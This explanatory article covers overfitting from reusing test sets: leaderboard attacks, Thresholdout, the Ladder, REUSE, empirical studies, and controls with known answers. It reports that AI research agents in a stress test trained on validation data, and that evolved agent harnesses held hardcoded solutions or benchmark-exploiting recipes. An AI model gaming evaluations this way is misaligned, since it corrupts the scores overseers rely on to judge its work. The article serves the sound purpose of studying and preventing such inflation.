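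As the number of programs grows, the vote's score keeps rising, while the best single score barely changes. The vote is a version of an attack that Blum and Hardt (2015) devised in *The Ladder* against the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. Their attacker discards the low scorers instead of reversing them. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often contestants could submit and how many digits of the score they saw. Hiding digits does little against this attack, because the attacker only needs to know whether each score is above or below half.

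A standard correction for the number of tests usually keeps the best single program from passing by luck, but it doesn't stop the vote. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. With 201 tests (the 200 programs and the vote) and an overall error rate of 5%, a candidate must score about 55.5% to pass. The luckiest program usually scores below that, but the vote passes easily even though it is no better than a coin toss.

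The correction assumes that someone could have listed the candidates before seeing any results. Nobody could have listed this vote, because the scores determined which programs to reverse. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns of reversals, and using the scores selected one that happened to suit these questions. A correction for all of them would require a score of about 77%, which the vote would not reach.

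Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prove a general version of this argument. If the feedback from a dataset amounts to b bits (b yes-or-no facts), it can take at most 2ᵇ forms, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵇ times what it would be for a candidate chosen in advance. Combining this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, gives a margin of error of

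ε = √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2n) )

where α is the accepted chance of an error. With 1,000 questions and α at 5%, the margin is 3.9 points if no feedback has reached the policy. It grows to 7.0 points after 10 bits and 26.6 points after 200. These are worst-case figures, and most searches extract far less from their feedback than the vote does. But they suggest how to make a holdout last longer, which is to release fewer bits.

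### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also designed an algorithm called Thresholdout. Whoever is running the search can study a separate training set freely but can access the holdout only through Thresholdout, which works as follows.

1. The searcher submits a query, which is any function that assigns each example a value from 0 to 1. For a classifier, the value would usually be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that the average is the accuracy.
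2. The algorithm computes the average on the training set and on the holdout. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, after adding random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. The searcher already knew that figure, and learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added and subtracts one from a budget.
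5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the 200 coin-tossers are scored by this procedure, with a training set of another 1,000 questions and a threshold well above the usual difference between two samples. Almost every query returns a training score, so the reversals fit the training questions. The resulting vote scores 64% on the training set and about 50% on the holdout. That difference exceeds the threshold, so the searcher receives a score near 50%.

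The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any one example in the holdout would barely change the probability of any response. It hides the faint correlations between the scores and individual answers that the vote exploits. Each noisy response still reveals a little about the holdout, and this adds up, which is why there is a budget.

The guarantee is that, for each query, the holdout average lies within a tolerance τ of the true average, except with probability β. It holds if the number of holdout examples is at least

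n ≥ max( 2B/(στ), ln(6/β)/τ² )

where B is the budget and σ sets the size of the noise. The number of queries doesn't appear, though a team that wants the guarantee to hold for all of its queries at once must choose a smaller β, which adds a logarithmic cost. According to Dwork and colleagues, a holdout can therefore answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, provided that few of them overfit.

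Queries that do overfit require a large holdout. With a tolerance of 5 points, a noise scale of half a point and β at 5%, each one in the budget requires 8,000 holdout examples, so a budget of ten requires 80,000. Measuring one candidate, fixed in advance, to the same tolerance would take about 740 fresh examples. The paper has a second bound that grows with the square root of the budget, but with these settings it only lowers the number of examples required once the budget reaches nearly 10,000. The noise on the threshold can also use up the budget when nothing has overfitted, so a long search needs a wide threshold and will miss small discrepancies.

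Thresholdout therefore suits very large datasets. A benchmark of 500 coding tasks can't meet the conditions for a 5-point tolerance with any budget, because the part of the formula that doesn't involve the budget requires about 1,900 tasks.

Some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm with a holdout of n examples can accurately answer more than about n² queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution and adapts each query to earlier answers. Thresholdout avoids this limit by using the holdout to answer only when a query overfits the training data. The Ladder avoids it by guaranteeing the accuracy of only the best score so far, not of every submission's score.

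### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt observed that a competition needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. It has three steps, stated here in terms of loss, where lower is better.

1. Compute the submission's loss on the holdout.
2. If the loss is lower than the best published loss by more than a step size η, publish the new loss, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
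3. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

With a step size of 5 points, a loss that starts between 0 and 1 can fall only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. The leaderboard's whole history can therefore be described by the dates of those improvements and the scores published on them. Blum and Hardt count all the possible histories and correct for that many tests. With k submissions and n examples, they show that the Ladder's published best differs from the true best by at most an amount proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), with high probability. On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting attack creates an error proportional to √(k/n), which grows much faster as submissions are added.

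The worst-case guarantee is still weak for datasets of ordinary size. With n = 4,000 labels and k = 1,000 submissions, the paper's formula gives a margin of about 22 points even with the best step size. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than an error proportional to √(log k / n), even if all the submissions are fixed in advance. They leave open whether a better method could reach that limit.

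In practice, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 labels, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. This version accepts a submission if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. They also adapted the attack to the Ladder by combining only the submissions that had improved the best score. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed within the error expected by chance from picking the best of that many random submissions. Among 200 random submissions, only about six will set a new record, so the attacker has little to combine.

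They then replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, and the differences among the top entries were not statistically significant. Because the contest had shown little overfitting, this test supports the claim that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition, but it can't show that the Ladder prevents overfitting by real contestants.

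This protection reduces the feedback contestants get. A submission that improves on the previous best score by less than the step size gets no credit, so the contestant can't tell it from a failure. The guarantee also weakens if one person holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A research loop can create the same problem by running several agents in parallel, each with its own best score, and letting them read one another's notes.

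Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why repeated use of a test set sometimes does little damage. Analysts who only check whether their latest version scores well above the previous best follow roughly the same rule. Karpathy's autoresearch instead accepts any improvement, however small, and shows the agent every score.

### Counting every possible history

The Ladder keeps the published score close to the truth, but it doesn't ensure that each accepted change is an improvement. Sun and colleagues designed REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution) for this purpose. A team picks an error level α, such as 5%, and with probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run improves the expected score.

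Before the search, the team sets aside an evaluation set that has played no part in development. The research policy can use separate development data freely. In each round, the policy proposes K candidates, and REUSE compares each one with the current version on the same evaluation set, using the paired sign test. If several pass, REUSE promotes the one with the largest measured gain. It then reports only which candidate won, if any, to the policy, without scores, p-values or a list of failed tasks.

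The policy learns only the sequence of decisions from the evaluation set. For any possible sequence, the policy's instructions, random numbers and development data determine what it would propose next. The comparisons it could make across all possible sequences therefore form an enormous list that is fixed before the search begins, as a Bonferroni correction requires, even though the search follows only one path through it.

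The list includes more tests than the search actually runs. If p promotions have occurred before round t, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to choose their rounds and Kᵖ ways to choose the winners. (C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.) For round 100, with three earlier promotions and eight candidates per round, there are 156,849 × 512, or about 80 million, possible histories. Each leads to eight candidates, so the correction must cover about 640 million comparisons at that point.

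REUSE allows each of these comparisons an error probability of

δ = α · wₜ · vₚ / ( C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ )

where wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)) and vₚ = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)). The two weights share out the error budget among rounds and among numbers of promotions. Half of δ goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

The total error probability is at most α, no matter how long the search runs or what the policy does. At round t with p promotions there are C(t − 1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹ comparisons. This number cancels the denominator in each comparison's error probability, so the sum over these comparisons is α · wₜ · vₚ. The round weights wₜ are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. Each equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the weights for all rounds add up to 1. The promotion weights vₚ add up to 1 in the same way.

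### The cost of each look

As the list of possible histories grows, the allowance for each comparison shrinks, and a candidate needs stronger evidence to pass. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate formula, valid for large samples, for the smallest real gain that the test can reliably detect:

Δ = √( 2d · ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of evaluation tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the candidate and the current version get different results. The table applies it to a loop with eight candidates per round, an error level of 5% and a disagreement rate of 10%.

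| Round | Promotions so far | Smallest detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Smallest detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 100 | 0 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 3 | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

With 2,000 tasks, the two versions disagree on about 200. A gain of 2.7 points means the candidate wins 127 of those and loses 73. At 6.0 points, it wins 160 and loses 40. A measured gain of about 1.2 points would pass an ordinary test planned in advance and run once at the 5% level.

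Rejections raise the requirement much less than promotions do. Ninety-nine rejections in a row raise it from 2.7 points to 4.0, because a long run of rejections is only one history and gives the policy little information. Three promotions add another 2 points. A team can therefore make many failed attempts on one holdout but should promote sparingly, for example by combining several small changes into one candidate before testing it.

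A cleverer formula might reduce this requirement, but probably not by much. Sun and colleagues study a broad class of rules that promote a candidate when its standardized gain crosses a threshold. They show that a policy given only the promotion decisions can defeat any such rule whose threshold rises too slowly. The policy attaches a useless random component to each genuine improvement and records which combinations are promoted. Those combinations tend to contain components that happen to suit the evaluation set. After enough promotions, the policy combines these components into one candidate that scores very well on the evaluation set but has no real advantage. The effect is the same as in the coin-tossers' vote, but here it arises entirely through promotion decisions. The proof uses graded scores, so it doesn't strictly cover tests that only record a pass or a fail.

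### The forest-cover experiment

The earlier experiment on forest types tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset of land measurements such as elevation and soil. The task was to distinguish one forest type from the other six. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, proposed changes to a standard machine learning pipeline, each changing at most two settings. Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches per method with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and another 30 per method with 10,000, and measured the real gains on separate data.

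They compared REUSE with seven other methods. Five promoted whichever candidate showed the largest positive gain on the evaluation set, and differed in how they chose which version to edit next. The other two applied a significance test. The PACE-style method tested each candidate at the 5% level with no further correction, and the Bonferroni-style method divided the 5% among all 1,600 potential tests in a run. The table shows REUSE and four of the others. Gains and optimism gaps are averages in percentage points, and the promotion counts cover all 30 runs.

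| Method | Real gain, 2,000 examples | False / all promotions | Optimism gap | Real gain, 10,000 examples | False / all promotions | Optimism gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight | 7.04 | 75 / 390 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 / 426 | 0.15 |
| Elite (edits one of the top four versions) | 6.72 | 89 / 429 | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 / 410 | 0.16 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 | 4 / 193 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 / 243 | 0.10 |
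| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 0 / 38 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 / 194 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 / 97 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 / 177 | 0.06 |

The highest false-promotion rate is 20.7%, for Elite with the smaller evaluation set. REUSE has the smallest optimism gaps in the table, but they are statistically indistinguishable from zero, given standard errors of 0.12 and 0.07 points. With 10,000 examples, REUSE's gap is also indistinguishable from that of the Bonferroni-style method.

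False promotions did surprisingly little damage here. Picking the best of eight produced 75 of them with the smaller evaluation set, yet the final system was about as good as REUSE's. Most of these changes probably had almost no effect, and later improvements outweighed them, though the worst promotion under that method lost 0.89 points. A team that only cares about the final system could reasonably accept this, but one that wants to know which changes helped, or for which every deployed change has a downside, has more reason to use the stricter test.

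The Bonferroni-style method also made no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptive reuse and shows the policy every score. With 2,000 examples, it was too strict to allow much progress, averaging 1.3 promotions per run. With 10,000, it came within 0.3 points of REUSE. The results therefore show the danger of uncorrected selection much more clearly than that of adaptive reuse, the problem that REUSE accounts for and the Bonferroni-style method does not.

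REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni-style method may also have little to do with counting histories. REUSE first tried its changes on development data and submitted a candidate to the evaluation set only if it gained at least 1.645 standard errors on the development data. None of the competing methods had such a filter. In a follow-up with the smaller evaluation set, the filter led to about four tests per run, and fewer tests mean a larger error allowance for each. Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE without the filter, which sent one candidate to the evaluation set in every round. It made 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style method's 1.3 and 6.5. The filter seems to have kept progress high, rather than the formula. A few REUSE runs also gained between 9 and 11 points, while no run of any other method gained more than 7.44,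 which suggests that the filtered search explored different configurations.

The test on the evaluation set did matter when the filter was weak. In another experiment, the researchers cut the development data from 20,000 examples to 500 and let through any candidate that showed a gain on them. REUSE then rejected all nine submitted candidates that brought no real improvement and accepted 47 that did. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions in ten runs, one of which lost 0.56 points.

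REUSE also produces a certificate, a running lower bound on the total improvement since the start. The bound held in every run but was very cautious. With 2,000 examples, it certified 0.92 points on average when the real gain was 7.02, because it subtracts a safety margin at every promotion. Comparing the final version directly with the first subtracts only one margin, which raised the certified gain to 3.10 points. With 10,000 examples, the direct comparison certified 5.33 of the 7.19 points gained. A team that wants to report its total progress should therefore make the direct comparison and reserve part of its error budget for it in advance.

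These results all come from one table of data and one small model that adjusted a limited set of options. Each test example took almost no time to score. Coding and research agents can rewrite whole programs, and their benchmarks often contain a few hundred tasks that take minutes or hours each. The mathematical guarantee also applies to them, but with 500 tasks the smallest detectable gains are twice those in the 2,000-task column above, rising to 5.4 points in the first round and 12 points in the last row. A gain of 12 points is impossible if two versions disagree on only 10% of tasks.

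### Fresh data for each candidate

A team can avoid reusing test data by drawing a new sample for every decision. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out rules for doing this. The team freezes a candidate before drawing its test sample, compares it with the current version on that sample, and divides the overall error budget among successive candidates. If anyone uses the result to modify the candidate, the modified version needs a new sample.

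No later candidate faces the same sample, so the correction doesn't have to cover possible histories. After the decision, the team can also release everything, including scores and failed tasks, and add the used sample to its development data. For many research teams this feedback is more useful than the statistical saving, since an agent can't learn what went wrong from a bare rejection.

The drawback is that using fresh tasks in every round takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, with eight candidates per round and a disagreement rate of 10%, a team would need more than 70,000 fresh tasks in total to detect a gain of 6 points in each of 100 rounds, if the eight candidates in a round share a sample. REUSE can do the same with 2,000 tasks, as long as there are no more than three promotions.

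Reusing a holdout can detect smaller gains than splitting it, even for a handful of tests. Suppose a team has 2,000 tasks and expects to test four candidates, one at a time. If it divides the tasks into four fresh sets of 500, the fourth test can detect a gain of about 5.2 points. If it uses all 2,000 tasks each time under REUSE, and two of the first three candidates were promoted, the fourth test can detect a gain of about 3.2 points. Fresh samples make more sense where new data keeps arriving at little cost, as in forecasting, than where experts must write every task by hand.

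Lonkar's own method would need even more data than calculated above. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the fact that two versions usually agree on most tasks. When they disagree on 10% of tasks, the method needs about ten times as many tasks to detect the same gain. It also needs a separate calibration sample for each candidate, on which the team compares the everyday evaluator with a more trusted one, such as a panel of human experts. Unlike REUSE and the Ladder, though, it can correct for a grader that favours a candidate's style. Lonkar tested it only in simulations, not on a real agent.

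A related approach uses anytime-valid tests, which remain correct even if someone checks the results after every new observation and stops when they look good. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses them to approve an agent's changes to itself, with a fixed error budget for the whole process. But these tests don't by themselves justify using old data to shape new candidates. The paper also leaves as an open conjecture whether the guarantees it borrows still hold once an agent produces the data and the evaluator that it learns from.

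### Seeing more than the decision

REUSE's guarantee requires the evaluation tasks to be an independent random sample that had no influence on the starting system, the development data or the policy. It also requires that the policy learn nothing from those tasks except the promotion decisions.

Showing the policy its scores breaks the second assumption. A score on 2,000 pass-or-fail tasks can take 2,001 values, which is about 11 bits of information, so eight candidates release up to 88 bits per round. A history of 99 decisions with three promotions amounts to only about 26 bits. If REUSE's correction had to cover every possible combination of scores, the smallest detectable gain would exceed 11 points by the third round. No candidate could pass, because the two versions in this example disagree on only 10% of tasks, which limits any gain to 10 points.

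A list of failed tasks reveals even more, since it can contain one bit for every task. Rounding the scores or reporting them less often reduces the leak, but the correction then has to count the rounded values too. Sun and colleagues mention rounded scores as a possible extension and leave the details to future work. The certificate would also leak information if the policy saw it, so REUSE only records it for later auditing.

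A researcher can also break the assumption by changing the agent's instructions after seeing the scores. Stopping the search because of the scores is harmless, since the guarantee covers every round. But if the researcher starts a second search on the same evaluation set and uses lessons from the first, the second search is a continuation of the first, and the round and promotion counts should carry over.

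The independence assumption can fail before the search starts. If the language model was trained on the evaluation tasks, or if the team chose its starting system by testing several on them, the evaluation set has already influenced the candidates, and the team can't detect this from any record of decisions. Related tasks, such as bugs from one repository, also violate the assumption. The sign test treats every win as independent, so its p-value is too small. A team can avoid this by treating each repository as one observation, but this makes the sample much smaller.

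Scores may be only slightly inflated even when a broken assumption removes the guarantee. In the forest-cover experiment, all seven competing methods showed the policy its evaluation scores for 200 rounds, but their average optimism gaps were below half a point.

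## How much repeated use has inflated scores in practice

Researchers reused the best-known machine learning test sets for years before anyone measured how much this inflated scores. Measured inflation has usually been far smaller than the theoretical maximum, with some exceptions in automated tuning and coding agents. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), testing k models on the same n examples, with each model designed using earlier models' scores, can inflate the result by as much as √(k/n), which is about 32 percentage points for 1,000 models and 10,000 examples.

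### New test sets for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 tests how well a program sorts small images into ten classes, and ImageNet tests how well it sorts larger ones into 1,000. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, using images from the original sources and following the original labeling instructions. They then tested classifiers from about a decade of research on the 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

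Every classifier did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A drop like this can come from overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, or chance. Chance accounts for only about a point on ImageNet.

To separate the other two, the researchers compared older classifiers with newer ones. If years of reuse had fitted the newer ones to the old images, their advantage should have shrunk on new images, but it grew. On CIFAR-10, one classifier beat another by 4.1 points on the old test set (97.1% against 93.0%) and by 8.1 points on the new one. The rankings barely changed on either benchmark.

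Harder images would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. If every new CIFAR-10 image is assumed to be harder by the same amount, chosen to match one classifier's drop, the model predicts the new scores of the six other CIFAR-10 classifiers they highlight to within about 0.6 points, from the weakest (85.6% on the old set) to the strongest (98.4%). So the newer classifiers show no extra overfitting.

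Small differences in labeling can make a test set this much harder. The researchers made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of images, varying only how often human workers had agreed that an image showed its class. Average accuracy on the three versions ranged from 11.8 points lower than on the original set to 2.1 points higher.

This comparison would miss overfitting that inflated every classifier's old score by the same amount. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in the workers' ratings had biased the choice of new ImageNet images. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Uniform overfitting could therefore account for roughly 3.6 points at most, unless the new images were easier in some other way.

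### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions give a cleaner comparison because the company splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set and see their score on the public part, while the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

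Thirty-four of the competitions used accuracy as the score. In all but one, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close. The organizers of that one confirmed that its public and private test sets were not a proper random split. Two more competitions showed substantial gaps among the top 10% of submissions. One had a public test set of only 90 examples, and the other's 4,000 examples came from seven people.

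There were still signs of mild overfitting. In most of the biggest competitions, the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. The gaps were smallest for each team's first attempt. They were typically under 1 point, but with hundreds of thousands of test examples, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that these results surprised people who run competitions. Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation, that researchers behave roughly like the Ladder. Another explanation applies to tests with many classes. In the coin-tossers' vote, reversing a wrong answer gave the right one, but in a 1,000-class test a wrong answer leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for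 reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that more classes reduce the worst-case inflation.

Both sets of results concern human researchers, who work slowly and mostly follow shared conventions. An AI agent can run a hundred experiments overnight and may try things a person would consider cheating.

### Squeezing an agent's solution into a short prompt

Bertran and colleagues tested agents directly on eight machine learning tasks, including image classification and language modeling. Each experiment used three separate agents, all running Claude Opus.

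1. An explorer edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score. It repeats this for up to several hundred rounds without ever seeing a validation example.
2. A compressor reads the explorer's logs and best script, then describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. A reproducer receives only that description and the training data, and builds a model from them. It has no access to the explorer's code, logs or validation scores, and may not do any tuning of its own.

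If the reproducer's model scores as well as the explorer's, the explorer's success probably didn't depend on memorized answers, because the description can hold only a small fraction of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 32-token description carries at most about 500 bits. The CIFAR-10 validation set in this experiment had 5,000 images, and each answer takes 3.3 bits, so the description could list at most about 150 answers, or 3% of the total.

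The formal guarantee is much weaker, because a few bits can inflate a score more than a list of answers can, as the coin-tossers' vote did. The worst-case margin in this example is about 19 points. Bertran and colleagues treat the token count as a rough measure of how much a strategy depends on the validation set. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, so a match is indirect evidence about the explorer's model.

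The explorers produced 41 successive best models across the eight tasks. With 32-token descriptions, the reproducers matched 38 of them, and all three failures were on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But the criterion for a match was generous, since a reproducer only had to score within 5% of the explorer and so could lose about 4.5 points from an accuracy of 94%. Better evidence is that the explorers' scores on test data that none of the agents saw stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

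The researchers further compressed one strategy for training a small language model, which made about 30 changes to the default settings. Five reproducers tried each description length, from 64 tokens down to 4. Performance held at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, where the description no longer included the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and two details of the network's design.

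That fall helps rule out the possibility that the reproducers already knew the solutions. The researchers also tested this by giving reproducers an empty description on six tasks. Those reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt and never matched the explorer's later results.

In another experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight tasks, it still did at least as well on unseen data. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, this feedback amounts to about 24 bits. On the five classification tasks, validation scores differed from scores on unseen data by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

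The severe overfitting described earlier, at 38 of 102 checkpoints, came from a stress test in which the agents could open the validation data and were told to maximize their score on it. On some tasks the researchers also shrank the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, even on the three tasks where only the instructions and access had changed.

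### Tuning on small datasets

Automated tuning of hyperparameters, the settings that a person normally chooses before training, causes more trouble. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs. They measured how much of the available improvement each run lost by trusting its validation scores:

relative overtuning = (final error − best error) / (first error − best error)

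All three errors are measured on separate test data. The best error is the lowest among the run's successive choices. If the first choice had an error of 20%, a later one 15% and the final one 16%, the run lost a fifth of its possible gain. A value above 1 means the final choice was worse than the first.

About 60% of runs lost none of the gain from tuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of it. But about 10% ended up worse than they started. These figures exclude the many runs in which tuning barely helped on the test data. One collection showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

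Most of these runs used random search, in which earlier scores don't influence later candidates, so the losses come mainly from picking the luckiest candidate rather than from adaptive reuse. Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two adaptive methods, which learn from earlier scores. The adaptive methods overtuned slightly more often but lost about a quarter less when they did. Schneider and colleagues suggest that these methods may smooth over some of the noise in the scores.

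The amount of data mattered more. One collection included datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and its simplest method held out a fifth of the examples for validation, so some runs compared 500 configurations on only 100 examples. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds of any overtuning by almost half. Averaging over 25 splits of the data instead of using one cut the odds by more than a third. Longer searches increased the risk, but the effect leveled off.

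### Harnesses fitted to one benchmark

A harness is everything around a language model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. In harness evolution, an agent rewrites the harness after reading logs and results from a set of tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested harness evolution with three language models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

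The researchers first evolved and scored harnesses on the same tasks. The initial harness solved 67.6% of tasks on average, and 79.0% were solved in at least one of the five rounds of evolution. Five attempts with the unchanged harness solved 82.0%, so the 79.0% figure doesn't show that evolution improved the harness. The best evolved harness solved 69.7% when scored by itself, only 2.1 points more than the initial one.

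Wang, Zhu and colleagues then evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best, and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average gain was zero. They interpret this as severe overfitting, which seems too strong, because the selected harness had gained little even on the tasks it evolved on, and an experiment with 34 test tasks could easily miss a real gain of a few points. A simpler reading is that most of the apparent progress came from repeated attempts.

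*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found clearer evidence of overfitting and attributes 89% of the gain from harness evolution to it, on average. Some harnesses contained hardcoded solutions, or recipes that exploited the way the benchmark generated its tasks. In the most extreme cases, the harness no longer called the language model. A recipe that exploits task generation also works on held-out tasks from the same benchmark, so a hidden holdout made of those tasks would not expose it. The compression test would probably miss it too, because a recipe can be very short.

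Moving a harness to another benchmark can expose these recipes. *Harmony Harness* (2026) moved harnesses between two secure-programming benchmarks. Those evolved with an earlier method, Meta-Harness, scored lower on the new benchmark than the unevolved harness did, with 39.3% against 42.9% in one direction and 36.7% against 46.7% in the other. The percentages suggest test sets of about 28 and 30 tasks, which would make the drops one task and three tasks. The paper's own method separates general improvements from benchmark-specific ones and transfers only the general ones. It scored 57.1% and 70.0%, so evolved improvements can carry over.

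Other researchers try to prevent the problem during the search. *TransHarness* (2026) evolves harnesses on tasks assembled separately from the target benchmarks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work on all five.

### Why the results differ

| Setting | Evaluation set | What the searcher received | Inflation |
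|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 10,000 and 50,000 images | Scores, with the answers available | No sign of growth over the years |
| Kaggle competitions | Usually thousands of examples or more | Public scores | Typically under 1 point |
| Research agents, ordinary runs | 5,000 to 50,000 examples on most tasks | A score or one bit per model | 0.0 to 1.9 points in the one-bit runs |
| Research agents, stress test | 200 to 5,000 examples on most tasks | All examples and answers | More than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
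| Hyperparameter tuning | As few as 100 examples | Scores | Final choice worse than the first in about 10% of runs |
| Harness evolution on Terminal-Bench | 45 or 89 tasks | Logs and test results | 2.1-point gain on the same tasks, none on new ones |

The size of the evaluation set explains much of this pattern. Suppose a search tries 100 equally good candidates, and any two get different results on 10% of the tasks. On average, the highest score will overstate that candidate's true accuracy by about 8 points on 45 tasks, 0.8 points on 5,000, and 0.25 points on 50,000. Similarity between candidates also reduces the inflation. If each candidate were right 70% of the time but they made their mistakes independently, any two would differ on 42% of the tasks and these figures would double.

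Validation set size can't explain the stress test results, since some of its sets were as large as those in the ordinary runs. In the stress test, the agents could read the answers and had a way to use them. In the ordinary runs, an agent submitted a model trained on other data and had no validation examples to copy. A harness is easier to corrupt because it is a program that can store solutions, much as the scripts in the Quran-recitation study stored verse numbers.

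Access to the answers doesn't always lead to cheating. Image researchers could have trained on the public CIFAR-10 test labels, but their colleagues would have treated that as misconduct. The agents in the stress test had instructions that pushed them toward cheating. Bertran and colleagues changed the instructions and the access together, so their experiment can't show how agents with the same access would behave under neutral instructions.

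The number of attempts alone is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. The largest of the Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions and showed almost no overfitting, because its public test set had about 249,000 examples. Similarly, if a research loop receives one score from several thousand hidden examples, its final score is probably inflated by no more than a point or two. Individual promotions can still be false, as about a fifth were under one method in the forest-cover experiment. A loop that rewrites its own code after reading detailed logs from a few dozen tasks can overfit much more, even in five rounds.

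## Using controls with known answers

A team can test its grader and its calculated error rate directly by running cases whose correct result it already knows. This helps because a hidden holdout can't reveal a fault in a grader that scores both the holdout and the other tasks, and a calculated error rate depends on its assumptions.

Laboratory scientists routinely use controls with known answers. PCR, the method behind many tests for viruses, copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Alongside the patients' samples, the lab runs a tube of pure water as a negative control and a tube known to contain the virus's genes as a positive control. If the water tests positive, something has contaminated the batch, and the lab can't trust any of its positive results. If the positive control tests negative, the reaction has failed, and the lab can't trust the patients'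 negative results.

Epidemiologists use negative controls to find biases they cannot measure directly. Studies of older people once suggested that flu vaccination prevented a large share of winter deaths. Researchers then looked at the weeks before the flu season, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, and found that vaccinated people were already less likely to die. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, which explained at least part of the apparent benefit.

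A team needs both positive and negative controls, because a grader that rejects everything or a research loop that never promotes anything would pass every negative control.

### Testing the evaluator alone

To test the evaluator, the team leaves out the research policy and submits work that it has prepared itself.

| Submission | Correct verdict | Likely cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Empty work, such as a blank answer or an unchanged program | No credit | The grader gives credit by default |
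| Mismatched work, such as a good solution to a different task | No credit | The grader rewards style or format |
| Reference solution | Full credit | The tests are too strict, the answer key is wrong, or the software environment is broken |
| Reference solution with one planted fault | Reduced or no credit | The grader never checks that part of the work |

The team writes down the correct verdict for each control first, then mixes the controls with ordinary submissions in the same format so that a judge model or human grader can't pick them out. The team should confirm that each reference solution passes before planting a fault in it, since otherwise a rejection could be due to either the planted fault or an existing problem. If the grader is a language model, the team should submit each control several times, because the verdict may vary.

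Each kind of control should have its own row in the results. If a grader catches every empty submission but only half the planted faults, a reader who sees only the 75% average can't tell that it misses half the faults.

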